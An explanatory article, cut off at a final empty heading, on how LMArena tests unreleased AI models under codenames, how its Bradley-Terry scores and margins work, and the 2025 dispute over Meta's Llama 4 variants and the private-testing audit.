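# Codename models on LMArena and the dispute over private pre-release testing

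## How Arena tests unreleased models

Arena is a public website where people compare AI models without seeing their names. A visitor types a request, two models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena uses millions of these votes to rank models on a leaderboard, which AI companies and the press widely cite as a measure of model quality. Some of the models are unreleased. Their providers, the companies that built them, put them on the site under codenames to learn how people respond to them, and Arena reports each model's results only to its provider. Users have speculated a good deal about these codename models, and since 2025 there has been a dispute over whether the practice distorts the leaderboard.

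The site began as a PhD project at the University of California, Berkeley. LMSYS, the research collective behind it, launched it in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena. The first leaderboard, in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ranked nine openly available models using about 4,700 votes. The project moved to its own site in September 2024 to gain more independence, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). In 2025 it became a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., operating as LMArena, as McKay reported in *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. In January 2026 Arena dropped the "LM" from its name and said it had more than 5 million monthly users.

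### A battle

Each comparison is called a battle. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of how Arena's voters have changed, describes the standard form. The platform picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation until they form a view, then votes for A, for B, for a tie or to reject both answers as bad. The models' names appear only after the vote.

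Hiding the models' names prevents voters from favoring a company because of its reputation. For the same reason, Arena counts only votes cast before the names are revealed, and its rankings exclude a separate mode in which users pick two models by name. Visitors can try to get around this by asking a model who built it. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that sets out the method, describes a keyword filter that discards conversations containing names such as "Claude" or "OpenAI".

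Blind voting does not remove every bias. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, and in May it began counting those votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the answer on the left had an advantage in these battles, as did models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena now corrects for both biases when it calculates scores.

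To test the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students judge a sample of battles again, blind, with a search engine available to check facts. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters who missed factual errors. They also expect the voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. An Arena score therefore measures what this particular group prefers, which overlaps with correctness but is not the same.

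For a codename model the reveal gives very little away. The voter learns the codename, and the provider stays hidden.

### From votes to a score

A plain win rate would make a poor ranking, because a model can win often by meeting weak opponents. Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every competitor a single strength. If model i has strength βi and model j has strength βj, then

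P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βj − βi))

Two models of equal strength each win half the time, and the further βi rises above βj, the closer model i's probability of winning comes to 1. Arena's software searches for the strengths that make the collected votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win for each model. The strengths of two models that have never been paired can still be compared if a chain of common opponents connects them.

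Only differences between strengths matter in the formula, so anyone is free to stretch the scale or shift its zero point. Arena presents the strengths on the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings:

Arena score = (400 / ln 10) × β + constant ≈ 173.7 × β + constant

If one model leads another by 100 points, the difference in β is 100 / 173.7, or about 0.576. Since e^(−0.576) is about 0.562, the leading model's predicted chance of winning is 1 / 1.562, or 64%. With a 200-point lead, it is 76%. The gaps at the top of the leaderboard are far smaller, and a 10-point lead gives a predicted win rate of only 51.4%, which is too close to even for any single user to notice.

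Arena started with real Elo ratings, which change after every game and give recent games more weight. That suits chess players, who improve and decline. A fixed version of a language model does neither, and Arena has the whole record of votes, so in December 2023 it switched to Bradley-Terry, where the order of the games makes no difference. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post on the switch, includes a case that shows how much depends on the assumption of fixed strength. Once LMSYS separated the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. Voters may have preferred the older version, but it had also faced an earlier set of users and opponents, so LMSYS put it back on the site. After 1,000 new votes it was still doing well.

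Arena also shows new models and leading models more often than others. To compensate, it gives less weight to each vote on a pair that it shows often.

### The margin of error

The score is an estimate of a model's true strength, which is the score it would settle on with unlimited votes. With a finite number of votes, the estimate will be a little too high or too low by chance. Arena therefore publishes a 95% confidence interval with each score. If Arena repeated the whole collection of votes many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

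If a model meets equally strong opponents whose scores are known, the margin of error on its win rate after n votes is about 0.98/√n. Near an even record, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 points of Arena score, so 1,000 votes leave a margin of roughly ±21 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many votes.

Real margins are somewhat wider because the opponents' scores are also estimates. In early September 2026, 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly rankings digest on a Chinese news site, listed the top model on the text leaderboard at 1507 ±5 after 27,189 votes and the second at 1505 ±4 after 72,099. Those intervals overlap almost completely, so the scores don't show which model is stronger. Arena publishes a "rank spread" next to each rank, which is the range of places the model could hold given every model's margin. It treats two models as tied when their spreads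 overlap.

With fewer votes, luck can move a model several places. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the study that started the dispute over private testing, Singh, Nan and colleagues submitted the same small model to Arena twice under different labels. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them.

### From anonymous label to removal

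Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy dated April 30, 2026, describes the current procedure. Arena adds each unreleased model to the site under a separate anonymous label. The model takes part in ordinary battles until its rating stabilizes, which requires at least 1,000 votes and usually more. The provider can withdraw it at any point before then. Once there are enough votes, Arena shares the results privately with the provider, passes on conversation data to help the company improve the model, and then removes the model from the site. A later, undated version of the policy keeps the same steps.

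Every battle must include at least one publicly available model, so two codename models are never paired with each other. At least 20% of battles must be between public models only, so unreleased models can appear in up to 80%.

For a released model, by contrast, Arena tells its users that the model has been added, collects at least 1,000 votes and publishes the score. Nobody can pause or cancel the test once it has begun. The provider must keep the model accessible for at least 30 days after launch, or the model loses its place on the leaderboard.

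The difference between released and unreleased models matters most when a model does badly. A released model's poor score is public, but the provider of an unreleased model can withdraw it, or see the result and decide not to release that version, and either way no score appears under the company's name. Arena acknowledges in its *FAQ* that providers test varying numbers of variants, and that a model goes on the leaderboard, under its official name, only if the company releases it and it meets Arena's own requirements. Arena initially labels the model's score "preliminary", a safeguard it added after the criticism of 2025.

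A provider can get a model onto the leaderboard before release only by letting users chat with it openly on Arena. To do this, the provider must publicly commit to a general release within two weeks of the score and confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

### What the 2024 policy disclosed

Much of this was public knowledge, although Arena and its critics later disagreed about whether any of it had been. LMSYS first published a policy on March 1, 2024. In the May 2024 version, a model counts as unreleased if its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are "neither open, nor available via a public API or service". An API is the interface through which other companies' software can use a model. The definition was public by April 30, 2024, when the software developer Willison (2024) quoted it on his blog while users were puzzling over a new model called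 gpt2-chatbot.

Under the same policy, providers could test such models anonymously and withdraw them. LMSYS would privately share the rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes with the provider, then remove the model. The leaderboard would list only models that outsiders could use. Anyone who read the policy in 2024 could work out that companies were seeing scores that the public was not, and that they could leave those scores unpublished.

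Arena's earlier policy disclosed anonymous testing but did not mention testing several versions of one model at the same time, the practice its critics cared about most. It referred to providers' "unreleased models" in the plural, which did not make clear whether this was allowed, and set no limit on their number. Singh and colleagues called parallel testing an "unstated policy". Arena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public for over a year, but promised to state explicitly that all providers may test multiple variants. By mid-2025, its *Chatbot Arena Policy* did so.

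### What each side gets out of it

A codename test gives a provider feedback that is hard to get in-house, from thousands of strangers who choose their own requests and have no brand name to sway them. It also keeps the product secret. Even Singh and colleagues, who want strict limits on the practice, accept that there are valid reasons to test models privately before a release. Users can try models for free that aren't available anywhere else, and their votes have some influence on which version a company releases. LMArena emphasized these benefits to users in a June 2025 post, where it said it had started working with providers in March 2024.

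The latest count of these tests, from spring 2025, appears in LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025), which reports more than 300 of them and more than 400 public models. The site has grown since then, so the total must be considerably higher by now.

Arena also benefits, because new models bring in voters. Chiang and colleagues saw daily votes jump whenever one arrived. In 2024, LMSYS said the project was funded by unrestricted donations of money and computing credits, but Arena now sells evaluations to businesses and AI labs. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year by June 2026.

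## Codename models and the speculation around them, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, guessing who made a codename model has become a familiar part of AI launches. Users have been fairly good at identifying the company behind a model but much worse at identifying the model itself, because most of their clues are traits that all of a company's models share.

### gpt2-chatbot

On Sunday, April 28, 2024, word spread on social media that Arena had a new model called gpt2-chatbot. It had no documentation or named maker. The name made little sense, since GPT-2 was a long-outdated model that OpenAI had released in 2019. Users could pick the new model from a menu and question it directly, but only eight times a day, according to the Ars Technica report excerpted in Slashdot's *Mysterious 'gpt2-chatbot' AI Model Appears Suddenly, Confuses Experts*.

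Many people guessed that gpt2-chatbot was GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, the expected successors to OpenAI's GPT-4. Willison (2024) favored GPT-4.5, because the improvement seemed too small for GPT-5. The Decoder's *Is OpenAI testing GPT-4.5?* (2024) said a lesser-known group might have released it to get attention.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, encouraged the speculation by posting on Monday evening that he had "a soft spot for gpt2". The next day LMSYS took the model offline, citing unexpectedly high traffic and limited capacity. Its statement, which appears in Axios' *Magical mystery chatbot is likely from OpenAI* (2024), listed gpt2-chatbot among the unreleased models that developers had given it for testing. On Wednesday Altman told an audience at Harvard that the model was not GPT-4.5, but he did not say whose it was.

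When asked what it was, the model answered that it was ChatGPT, built by OpenAI on the GPT-4 architecture. Willison also found what appeared to be its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation, which contained the same description. Neither is strong evidence of who built the model. A developer can write anything in a system prompt. Many models also learn from text that ChatGPT produced, and some of them wrongly introduce themselves as OpenAI's. Andrew Gao, a Stanford researcher who followed the model closely, called its answer a "weak signal" for this reason, VentureBeat reported.

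People judged the model's abilities mostly from examples shared online. Gao posted its solution to an International Mathematical Olympiad problem. Someone else got a working Snake game on the first try, and a third person compared its drawing of a unicorn with one by Anthropic's Claude. These examples show that the model could do such things at least once, but not how often it failed, since few people post failures. Reports on its factual accuracy conflicted. Willison thought it made up fewer details about people and conference speakers than earlier models did, while some of the testers in The Decoder's report saw more invented facts than with GPT-4 Turbo. Willison complained of an opaque release that had the whole internet running "non-scientific 'vibe checks' in parallel", a remark Landymore quoted in *Mystery Deepens as Super Powerful AI Appears, Then Disappears*. Arena's blind votes were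 better evidence, but the results were private.

On the night of Monday, May 6, two more models appeared: im-a-good-gpt2-chatbot and im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot. Altman had posted the first of these names a day earlier. This time users couldn't select the models from the menu and had to enter battles and hope that one would come up, according to Gizmodo's *Powerful New Chatbot Mysteriously Returns in the Middle of the Night*. Many people concluded that OpenAI was comparing new versions with each other. If they were right, the public was seeing private variants a year before the dispute about them began.

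So many people then tried the model that Arena displayed error code 429, which a web service returns when it has received too many requests. The error text accidentally revealed details of OpenAI's own API platform. Willison (2024), in *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI*, treated this as proof that the model was OpenAI's. An error message is better evidence than a model's description of itself, because the model doesn't write it. But the message identifies the service that handles the request, and that service may be hosting another company's model. Many services also copy the format of OpenAI's API, so an error in that format points to OpenAI only if it includes details that only OpenAI's platform would produce.

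OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13. The mystery model had been a test of it, so people had guessed the company correctly but not the product. For a short time, people discussed a GPT-4o score that was not yet on the public leaderboard. In *Update the graph to include gpt4-o*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, jerpint asked the maintainer of a chart of Arena scores to add "gpt2-chatbot aka gpt4-o". The maintainer had to wait until LMSYS published the result.

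### sus-column-r and the hunt for Strawberry

By August 2024, people were watching Arena for the next secret model, and two appeared at about the same time. The AI Pulse's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Teases “Strawberry”* identified them as anonymous-chatbot and sus-column-r.

The best-known wrong guess of that month was that anonymous-chatbot was Strawberry, a secret model OpenAI was reportedly working on. Anonymous-chatbot was an update to ChatGPT-4o, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI used in ChatGPT. Altman had just posted a picture of a strawberry, and testers told one another that anonymous-chatbot reasoned better than GPT-4o or any other leading model. The newsletter The Rundown AI passed on the theory.

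LMSYS announced on August 14 that the update had taken first place with more than 11,000 votes. Its score of 1314 put it 17 points ahead of an experimental Gemini from Google, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard* (2024). A 17-point lead corresponds to winning only about 52% of battles, so the votes supported a much more modest conclusion than the rumors.

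The other model, sus-column-r, came from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI disclosed this itself at launch, so no leak or tokenizer test was needed to identify the model. On August 13, xAI's *Grok-2 Beta Release* (2024) confirmed that an "early version" of its new model, Grok-2, had been on Arena under that name, and said it was beating Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo there. In a post dated August 14 and reproduced by Maginative (2024), LMSYS announced that the results were public, with the model in third place overall on more than 12,000 votes.

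The third-place result was for an "early version" of Grok-2, and xAI did not say how far that version differed from the one customers could use. Three months later Grok-2 was outside the top five, though still ahead of every model from a company other than OpenAI or Google, according to Tom's Guide's *Google drops new Gemini model and it goes straight to the top* (2024). Stronger models had arrived in the meantime, which can lower a model's rank without lowering its score, so the drop doesn't show that the early score was too high.

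### The Gemini-Exp releases

Google's experimental models of November 2024 carried the company's name, so nobody had to guess who made them. Their names gave the release date, as in Gemini-Exp-1114. Like the codename models, they had an Arena ranking ready at release, based on votes cast beforehand.

Arena announced the first result on November 14. Gemini-Exp-1114 had received more than 6,000 votes over the previous week and shared first place with the September version of ChatGPT-4o. Neowin's *Google's latest experimental Gemini model beats OpenAI's GPT-4o model* gave its score as 1344, against 1301 for the previous Gemini. With 6,000 votes, the margin of error is roughly ±9 points, so the 43-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

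The Decoder reported that Gemini-Exp-1114 won 50% of its direct comparisons with GPT-4o and 62% of those with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model fell to fourth in Arena's ranking with "style control", which statistically corrects for features such as answer length and headings, so part of its lead came from how it presented its answers.

Google's lead lasted less than a week. OpenAI released a new ChatGPT-4o on November 20 and took first place, and Google responded the next day with Gemini-Exp-1121. Arena's announcement, quoted by TestingCatalog (2024), put the new Gemini 20 points above its predecessor and level with OpenAI's model. Gemini-Exp-1114 had already slipped to third. Willison (2024), in *Say hello to gemini-exp-1121*, followed the changes as they happened and complained mainly about the names. On December 6 Google released another experimental model, Gemini-Exp-1206, which took first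 place outright, according to Neowin's *Google's new Gemini model now holds the No. 1 spot* (2024).

A model can't collect thousands of votes on the day it comes out, so Google must have had these Gemini-Exp models on Arena earlier under other labels, though it is less clear which ones. TestingCatalog's *Experimental AI models from OpenAI and Google flood lmarena* reported two Google models that November, Secret Chatbot and Mystery Gemini 3. Secret Chatbot reportedly did very well, and TestingCatalog guessed that it might be a larger version of a Gemini model released the week before. Mystery Gemini 3 seemed less impressive. No firm evidence connects either codename with a particular Gemini-Exp release, and outsiders couldn't tell how many candidates Google had tried before choosing one.

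### nano-banana

In early August 2025, Arena added an image model called nano-banana. It could edit a photograph from written instructions while keeping the people in it recognizable, which earlier tools did badly. Examples spread quickly, and users called it a "Photoshop killer".

Most people suspected that Google had made Nano Banana. Design Compass' *Nano Banana, a mystery AI model with overwhelming performance* (2025) cited the texture of the images and Google's habit of naming internal projects after fruit. Others suggested that the model was related to Alibaba's Qwen Image or came from an independent lab, according to Human Academy's *Nano-Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image)*. Google employees then began posting bananas on X, and on August 26 the company confirmed that it had made the model, officially named Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

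The guess that Nano Banana came from Google was correct, but the fruit in its name had nothing to do with the company. In *How Nano Banana got its name*, an account from inside Google, Marini (2026) reports that the team already had a technical name for the model but still needed a codename for Arena. At 2:30 a.m. a colleague messaged Naina Raisinghani, a product manager, that they had to submit one. She combined two of her own nicknames, Naina Banana and Nano. Codenames are easy to over-interpret because a provider can choose any name, including one that points to a rival.

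Style is a somewhat better clue, for text as well as images. Models from one company often share textures, layouts or recurring phrases. But a company can change these traits between versions, and models trained on similar data, or on each other's output, can look alike. High quality alone only narrows the search to companies that could plausibly have achieved it.

In this case the votes matched the excitement. Beebom's *The Mysterious Nano-Banana Image Model is From Google* reported that Google's model entered the image-editing leaderboard with a score of 1,362. LMArena's *What is Nano Banana?* counted more than 2.5 million votes for the model and a lead of 171 points, the largest in the site's history at that time. A lead of that size means winning about 73% of battles against the runner-up. With 2.5 million votes, the margin of error from chance is below half a point, far too small to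 explain the lead.

The codename then replaced the official name in everyday use. Google adopted it, put a banana emoji in the Gemini app and called the next version Nano Banana Pro. *Nano Banana 2* (Raisinghani, 2026) introduced another model under the brand in February 2026. Google's developer documentation, *Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana)*, gives both names.

### Kibitz

Early on October 22, 2026, a model called Kibitz appeared on Arena. Within a day, users believed it was Kimi K3.1, a forthcoming model from the Chinese company Moonshot, mainly because of its tokenizer.

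Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. Companies often build their own tokenizers. A few tokens serve as control signals, for example to mark where a message ends. If someone types the exact string reserved for such a signal, the software may convert it into the signal itself, and the model then can't repeat the string as ordinary text. A model with a different tokenizer processes the string as ordinary text and can repeat it.

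An account on X called @aitrackerbot tested Kibitz by asking it to repeat 11 strings that are special in Moonshot's models. 凤凰网's *Kimi K3.1藏不住了* (2026), an article about the coming launch, reported that Kibitz made mistakes in two rounds in a row. Known Kimi models made similar mistakes, while comparison models from seven other laboratories repeated the strings correctly.

The tokenizer test is good evidence that Kibitz belongs to the Kimi family but weak evidence that it is K3.1. Code that developers had submitted to SGLang, a program for running language models, indicated that K3.1 would keep the tokenizer and special tokens of its predecessor, K3, so the test couldn't tell the two apart. K3 was also available for anyone to download, so another company could have built Kibitz on top of it. Only two months earlier, a tokenizer analysis had wrongly linked an anonymous model called Ox Alpha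 to Microsoft (Constantin, 2026, *A free AI model is winning over developers*). The Chinese company Z.ai had made the model.

Other clues pointed toward Moonshot. 凤凰网 reported that K2.5, K2.6 and K3 had been tested anonymously as Kiwido, Kiwire and Kivine, which begin with "Ki", as Kibitz does. Developers had noticed the identifier "kimi-k3-1" in Moonshot's API by late September, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3.1 identifier reportedly surfaces in Moonshot API registry* (2026). The day before Kibitz arrived, "k3.1" appeared briefly in the settings of Moonshot's coding tool. These leaks show that K3.1 was close to release, but not that Kibitz was K3.1.

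Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, the day after Kibitz appeared. The timing fits, but 凤凰网 still treated the identity as unsettled that day, and *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) does not connect the two. The attribution rests on the clues above, and neither Moonshot nor Arena is known to have confirmed it. Kibitz was probably a Moonshot model and could plausibly have been K3.1 Pro.

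The public had only examples to judge Kibitz by. In one test, it built a 3D garden with a pagoda and cherry trees in about a third of the time that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Max needed. The tester found Astra's garden just as attractive, and it also changed from day to night. Another user compared Kibitz with several rivals and preferred Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Better evidence on K3.1 Pro came with its release. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that it scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of longer computer tasks, up from 13% for K3. How much of this applies to Kibitz depends on whether the two are the same model.

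### Anonymity as publicity

An anonymous test can be both useful research and good advertising. In gpt2-chatbot's first week, Axios asked whether the release was a test or a tease. Altman's posts suggest that OpenAI at least enjoyed the attention. With nano-banana, the attention came from users first, and Google joined in later. In both cases, people tried the model, published its best outputs and argued over who made it before the company said anything about it. 凤凰网 estimated in an article on Kibitz that more than half of the promotion is done by the time a company comes forward.

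The method can also backfire. 凤凰网 noted that after a launch, some users find the model less impressive than they remember and ask whether it is the one they tried. This is most likely because only the most striking examples had circulated. But the suspicion is sometimes reasonable, since a provider may test one version and release another, and outsiders can rarely check.

The same practice has spread to OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one API. Ox Alpha appeared there on August 20, 2026, free of charge, and processed about 23.2 trillion tokens in a week, twice as many as any other model, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026). On August 26 Z.ai revealed that it was GLM-5.3-Flash. In an early user test it solved about 8 of 10 programming tasks, but on a larger sample the rate fell to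 about 63%, as 凤凰网's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026) reported. Privacy was a more serious problem, because developers were giving the model their own code. OpenRouter's listing, *Ox Alpha*, stated that the anonymous provider kept prompts and answers but did not use them for training, while OpenCode, a coding tool that offered the same model, advertised that nothing would be retained. Users had to choose which statement to believe without knowing which company held their data. Named companies don't always keep such promises either. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), a November notice that does not mention Ox Alpha, announced the removal of three providers after security researchers found signs that some were not following their own data policies.

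## Llama 4 and the audit of private variants

Meta's Llama 4 is the best-known case of a provider testing one version of a model on Arena and releasing another. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high Arena score for a version of Llama 4 that it had not released. Later that month, Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had also tested 27 private variants on the site before the launch. Advertising an unreleased version's score and privately testing many variants are separate problems, because a company can do either without the other.

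### Two versions of Maverick

On April 5, 2025, Meta announced Scout and Maverick, the first Llama 4 models, in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). Anyone could download their weights. In a launch post that Willison copied to his blog, Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, praised Maverick's performance for its cost and said an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on Arena, which put it in second place. The leaderboard listed this version as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental.

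Readers could see the word "experimental", but as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out, they were not told that the result did not apply to the model they could download. Testers soon noticed that Maverick behaved differently on Arena than elsewhere, even when they used Meta's recommended system prompt.

In an April 8 response that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the policy was not what Arena expected from providers. Arena also promised to tighten its rules, added the downloadable version to the site and published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, with the requests, the answers and the votes. The answers were consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's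 *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

By April 12 the released version was ranked separately, in 32nd place. The experimental version had ranked second, and applying style control lowered it only to fifth. The tuning therefore seems to have done more than add length and formatting. It may have changed the tone, which style control can easily miss. The 30-place gap between the two versions makes the difference look larger than it was, because many models in that part of the leaderboard had nearly the same score.

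The public version of Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models at its release on an index that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, according to the group's *Llama 4 Maverick*. This index and Arena's leaderboard cover different models, so their ranks aren't directly comparable, but Maverick apparently did better on tests with fixed answers than with Arena's voters.

Meta replied that it experiments with many versions of its models and that this one was optimized for chat. Heise online noted that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid custom versions. Al-Dahle denied that Meta had trained on the benchmarks' test questions, and said the uneven quality came from services that were still adjusting their Llama 4 software. That may explain some of the poor answers early users got, but not the difference between the two versions, since Meta itself described the one on Arena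 as a special chat version.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was blunter when he left the company. He told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. But he had also said he'd had almost nothing to do with the Llama project since its first release, so he may have known this only secondhand.

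Under Arena's 2026 rules, if users can chat openly with a model before release and the released version turns out to differ, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

### How the audit worked

The study of private variants began when researchers at the Canadian AI company Cohere noticed in late 2024 that Arena was showing their open model Aya Expanse much less often than proprietary models. They asked Arena about it in November and learned during the discussion that some providers were testing several variants in private.

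Arena removes private battles from the data it publishes, so Singh and colleagues had to collect their own. From January to March 2025 they ran a script that entered battles on the site, about 150 a day and 5,864 in all. The script asked the two models "Who are you?", sometimes adding that they should give only their name and who trained them. It then asked an easy question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie. Arena's filter discards conversations like these, so the audit should have had little or no effect on the rankings.

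After each vote, the script recorded the two names that Arena displayed. If a codename model's responses consistently identified the same company as its maker, the researchers attributed the model to that company. They also collected about 500 battles in March from the vision leaderboard, which ranks models on requests that include images.

| Provider | Private models on the main leaderboard | Further models seen only on the vision leaderboard |
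|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 16 |
| Google | 10 | 0 |
| Amazon | 7 | 0 |
| Cohere | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 0 |
| xAI, Alibaba, Reka and StepFun | 1 each | 0 |
| Unidentified | 14 | 0 |

Including vision models, Meta's total is 43 private variants. Cohere's four models on the main leaderboard were part of the study's own experiments on how much private testing helps.

Meta had the most models regardless of who made the 14 unidentified ones, which had names such as kiwi, maxwell and dry_goods. If all 14 had been Google's, Google would have had 24, still fewer than Meta. The order below Meta could easily change if the 14 were identified.

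### How far to trust the counts

A model's answer about who made it is weak evidence, as the guesses about gpt2-chatbot had already shown, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have misattributed some models. Llama models are particularly hard to attribute because other companies can download one, train it further and put the result on Arena, where its answers may still name Meta as its maker. Nvidia's two codename models were built on Llama, and the researchers could distinguish them from Meta's only because their answers also mentioned Nvidia.

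The amount of evidence also varies a lot by model. A model called kronus named Meta in 73 replies. Seven models called unicorn-engine, numbered 1 to 7, did so in only 18 replies between them, with just one reply each for two of them. Without these seven, Meta's count would fall to 20, still twice Google's.

Arena's own statements broadly support this account. It confirmed that it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release, as it had helped many other providers with their models, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. It later published a list of what it considered the study's factual errors, which did not include the figure of 27. When the study appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, its abstract no longer named Meta but still described "one provider testing 27 private variants".

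The count could also be too low. A script that records 150 battles a day will miss some models that Arena shows rarely, and providers can use one codename for several versions. OpenAI's anonymous-chatbot turned up in the audit in January 2025, five months after an update to ChatGPT-4o had appeared under the same label.

The timing matters more for comparisons between companies. The audit covered the three months before Llama 4 came out, when Meta had strong reason to be testing, and Singh and colleagues say they may have undercounted providers with fewer launches in that period. But OpenAI's GPT-4.5, xAI's Grok-3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached Arena during those months, and the audit found far fewer private models from those companies. Some of their testing may have happened before January. As evidence that the practice was older, the researchers cite Google's two Gemini-Exp models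 of November 2024, which reached first place so close together that their tests probably overlapped.

It is safer to say that the audit found 27 Meta models between January and March than to repeat the study's caption that Meta tested them all "in March alone". The study's table of how often each model appeared gives dates for 15 of the 27, and two of those dates are in February (the 17th for frost and the 27th for anonymous-engine-2). The table lists only the day each model appeared most often, so both could have stayed on the site into March.

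### Who receives the data

Private testing also gives providers data. When Arena sends a user's request to a model through the provider's API, the provider receives the text and can keep it. The provider sees the user's vote only if Arena shares it. A company whose model runs on someone else's servers doesn't receive the requests directly, and has to use public data or ask Arena for a sample.

Singh and colleagues estimated each company's share of this data from the number of battles its models had played. Google had received 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Open-weight models are free to download, but their licenses are more restrictive than those of fully open-source models. Arena had collected about 3 million votes by then, each comparing two answers, so a fifth of the data is more than a million requests.

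In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models, which left out open-weight models such as Llama, and gave its own figure of 40.9% for all open models. The two sides' figures are closer when both include open-weight models. The May 2025 version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight models, a total of 38.6%.

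They disagree more about whether the distribution is fair. A provider gets more requests if it has more models on the site or if Arena shows its models more often. When Cohere ran three variants at once for the study, its share of requests was 19.4%, compared with 5.9% for a single variant. Arena's choice of which models to show also affects the shares. On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in about 34% of the battles the script recorded, while no model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI ever exceeded 3.4%.

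LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, regardless of who made them, to give users a better experience. This is a reasonable policy for released models, but the Google model shown most often was enigma, a codename model that appeared in 52 of 152 battles on January 31. Arena also gives private variants the extra battles it gives to new models, which leaves fewer for public ones. Retirements added to the imbalance. By spring 2025, 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired, and that share was higher among open models.

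### Does Arena data help a model win?

A large share of the data is an advantage only if it can improve a model's results. One reason to think it can is that users repeat requests. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models and found that 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 came up again word for word in January. A company that has one month's requests therefore already has some of the requests that models will be tested on the next month.

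To measure the benefit, the researchers took a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere and trained three copies of it further, each by the same amount. Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

They then tested the three models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests that Arena's team had selected from its users' conversations. Each model answered the same requests as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The Cohere model trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons. The version trained with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the version with 70% won 49.9%, about equal to the Llama model. The study's claim of a 112% gain refers to the increase from 23.5% to 49.9%.

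Results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, hardly changed. The three models scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to Arena.

LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests judged by a language model instead of human voters, so the experiment can't show that a model would gain 112% on Arena itself. This is correct, and the number shouldn't be quoted as a gain in Arena results. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a test can rank ordinary models correctly and still overrate one that has trained on very similar material. The experiment makes it likely that training on Arena data improves a model's results on Arena, but it doesn't show by how much.

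The conclusion about general ability is weaker. MMLU mostly tests knowledge that a model acquires early in training, so a short period of further training on conversations probably wouldn't change the score much, even if it made the model a better assistant. A fairer test would have used open-ended requests from people who don't use Arena. Without one, the results may mean either that the model learned the habits of Arena's voters or that it became better at answering real questions. Arena favors the second explanation. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it said that if testing and data help models suit "millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing".

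The experiment also does not show that Google, OpenAI or anyone else has trained on Arena requests. Singh and colleagues think it is likely because a high rank is so valuable, but they have no direct evidence.

### Was access equal?

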